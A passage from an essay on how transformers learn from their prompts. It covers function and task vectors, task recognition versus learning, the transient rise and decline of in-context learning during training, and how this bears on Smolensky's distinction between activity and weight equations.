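The model mostly followed the vector even though it could still read the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a similar vector, which triggers the task even in ordinary text unlike the original prompt. To some extent, they could also add these vectors together to trigger more complex tasks. Like the directions that narrow fine-tuning adds, a single vector changes what the model does across different inputs.

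A sceptic could say that none of this is learning. GPT-J can already name the capitals of many countries, so the examples may only indicate which of its abilities to use. In support, Dherin and colleagues cite work by Sewon Min and colleagues, who replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance dropped only a little. Researchers therefore distinguish task recognition from task learning, as *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes.

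Recognition probably explains much of what happens with capitals and translation, but it can't explain all in-context learning. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models begin to follow switched labels. The regression problems also had new coefficients each time, so the small transformers had no stored answer to recognise.

Hendel and colleagues tested tasks with one-token answers, and they doubt that a single vector would be enough for more complex tasks. It is also unclear how a model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples, but describes the mechanism as still "poorly understood". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses negated sentences to examine whether one vector works for every suitable input, which it proposes as a possible sign of systematicity.

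### When the weights take over

Training can also remove a network's ability to learn from its prompt. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image, and some of the eight always showed the same character as the unlabelled one. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it in its weights.

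To find out whether the network was using the prompt or its weights, the researchers tested it on prompts that gave familiar characters new labels, 0 or 1, at random. Only a network that uses the prompt can do better than chance on this test. Accuracy rose at first and later fell. Meanwhile, the network slowly got better at labelling characters that didn't appear among the prompt's labelled images, which it could do only by using its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it didn't reveal the decline. Earlier experiments had missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of these ran for 50 million.

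Making the networks deeper didn't reliably prevent the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and so did making some characters moderately more common than others, as some words are in a language. When the imbalance was extreme, in-context learning never appeared. The decline is roughly the reverse of grokking. A penalty on large weights, which helps produce grokking, seemed to prevent the decline.

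Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning later in the training of a two-layer transformer. The network had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the prompt for it to copy. When a prompt swapped the usual labels of two characters, the network followed the prompt early in training but gave the memorised label by the end.

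Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it. In the first layer, attention heads initially attended to the previous token, which links each label to the image before it. Later, each token attended to itself.

The shared layer helped in-context learning develop. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every prompt, so that memorising was useless, the network made little progress for a long time. The network learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to the hybrid strategy.

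This partly resembles Smolensky's account of practice, since a method that works for new cases is later replaced by knowledge of particular ones. But in his account, a network builds its direct connections from the experience of following rules. In these networks, the slowly forming knowledge in the weights also helped the faster method get started.

In-context learning doesn't always decline with more training. When one of the images in the prompt was identical to the one the network had to label, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. According to *Toward understanding in-context vs in-weight learning*, earlier work also found that in-context and in-weight learning can emerge together when a few classes are common and many are rare. Language has this pattern, so the decline in small networks is a poor guide to whether a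 large language model would lose in-context learning with more training.

### Learning in the activities

Smolensky used two equations to describe a network, one for how its activities change and one for how its weights change during training. In-context learning involves only the equation for activities.

A layer that applies y = 2x after one pair of examples and y = −x after another has picked up each rule from the prompt, whether we call the process learning or inference. If we reserved the word "learning" for changes to the weights, his premise would be true by definition, but we could no longer use it to explain how networks come to do new tasks.

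A better version of the premise is that the weights hold the ability to learn from the prompt, and the activities hold what the network has learned from it. In the one-layer example, training sets the step size and the roles of x and y, and the examples in the prompt supply the rule. The experiments with handwritten characters support the first half, because further changes to the weights removed the ability. The task vectors support the second half, because replacing a pattern of activity changed which task the network performed.

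In Smolensky's derivation, the connections between concepts, P⁻¹WP, are the same for every prompt, so a rule learned from the prompt must appear among the concept strengths instead. A concept-level law therefore needs a variable for the current task. A law with variables only for corn and colours would fail if the examples in the prompt showed how to form plurals. For simple tasks, Hendel and colleagues found a task variable that they could change directly.
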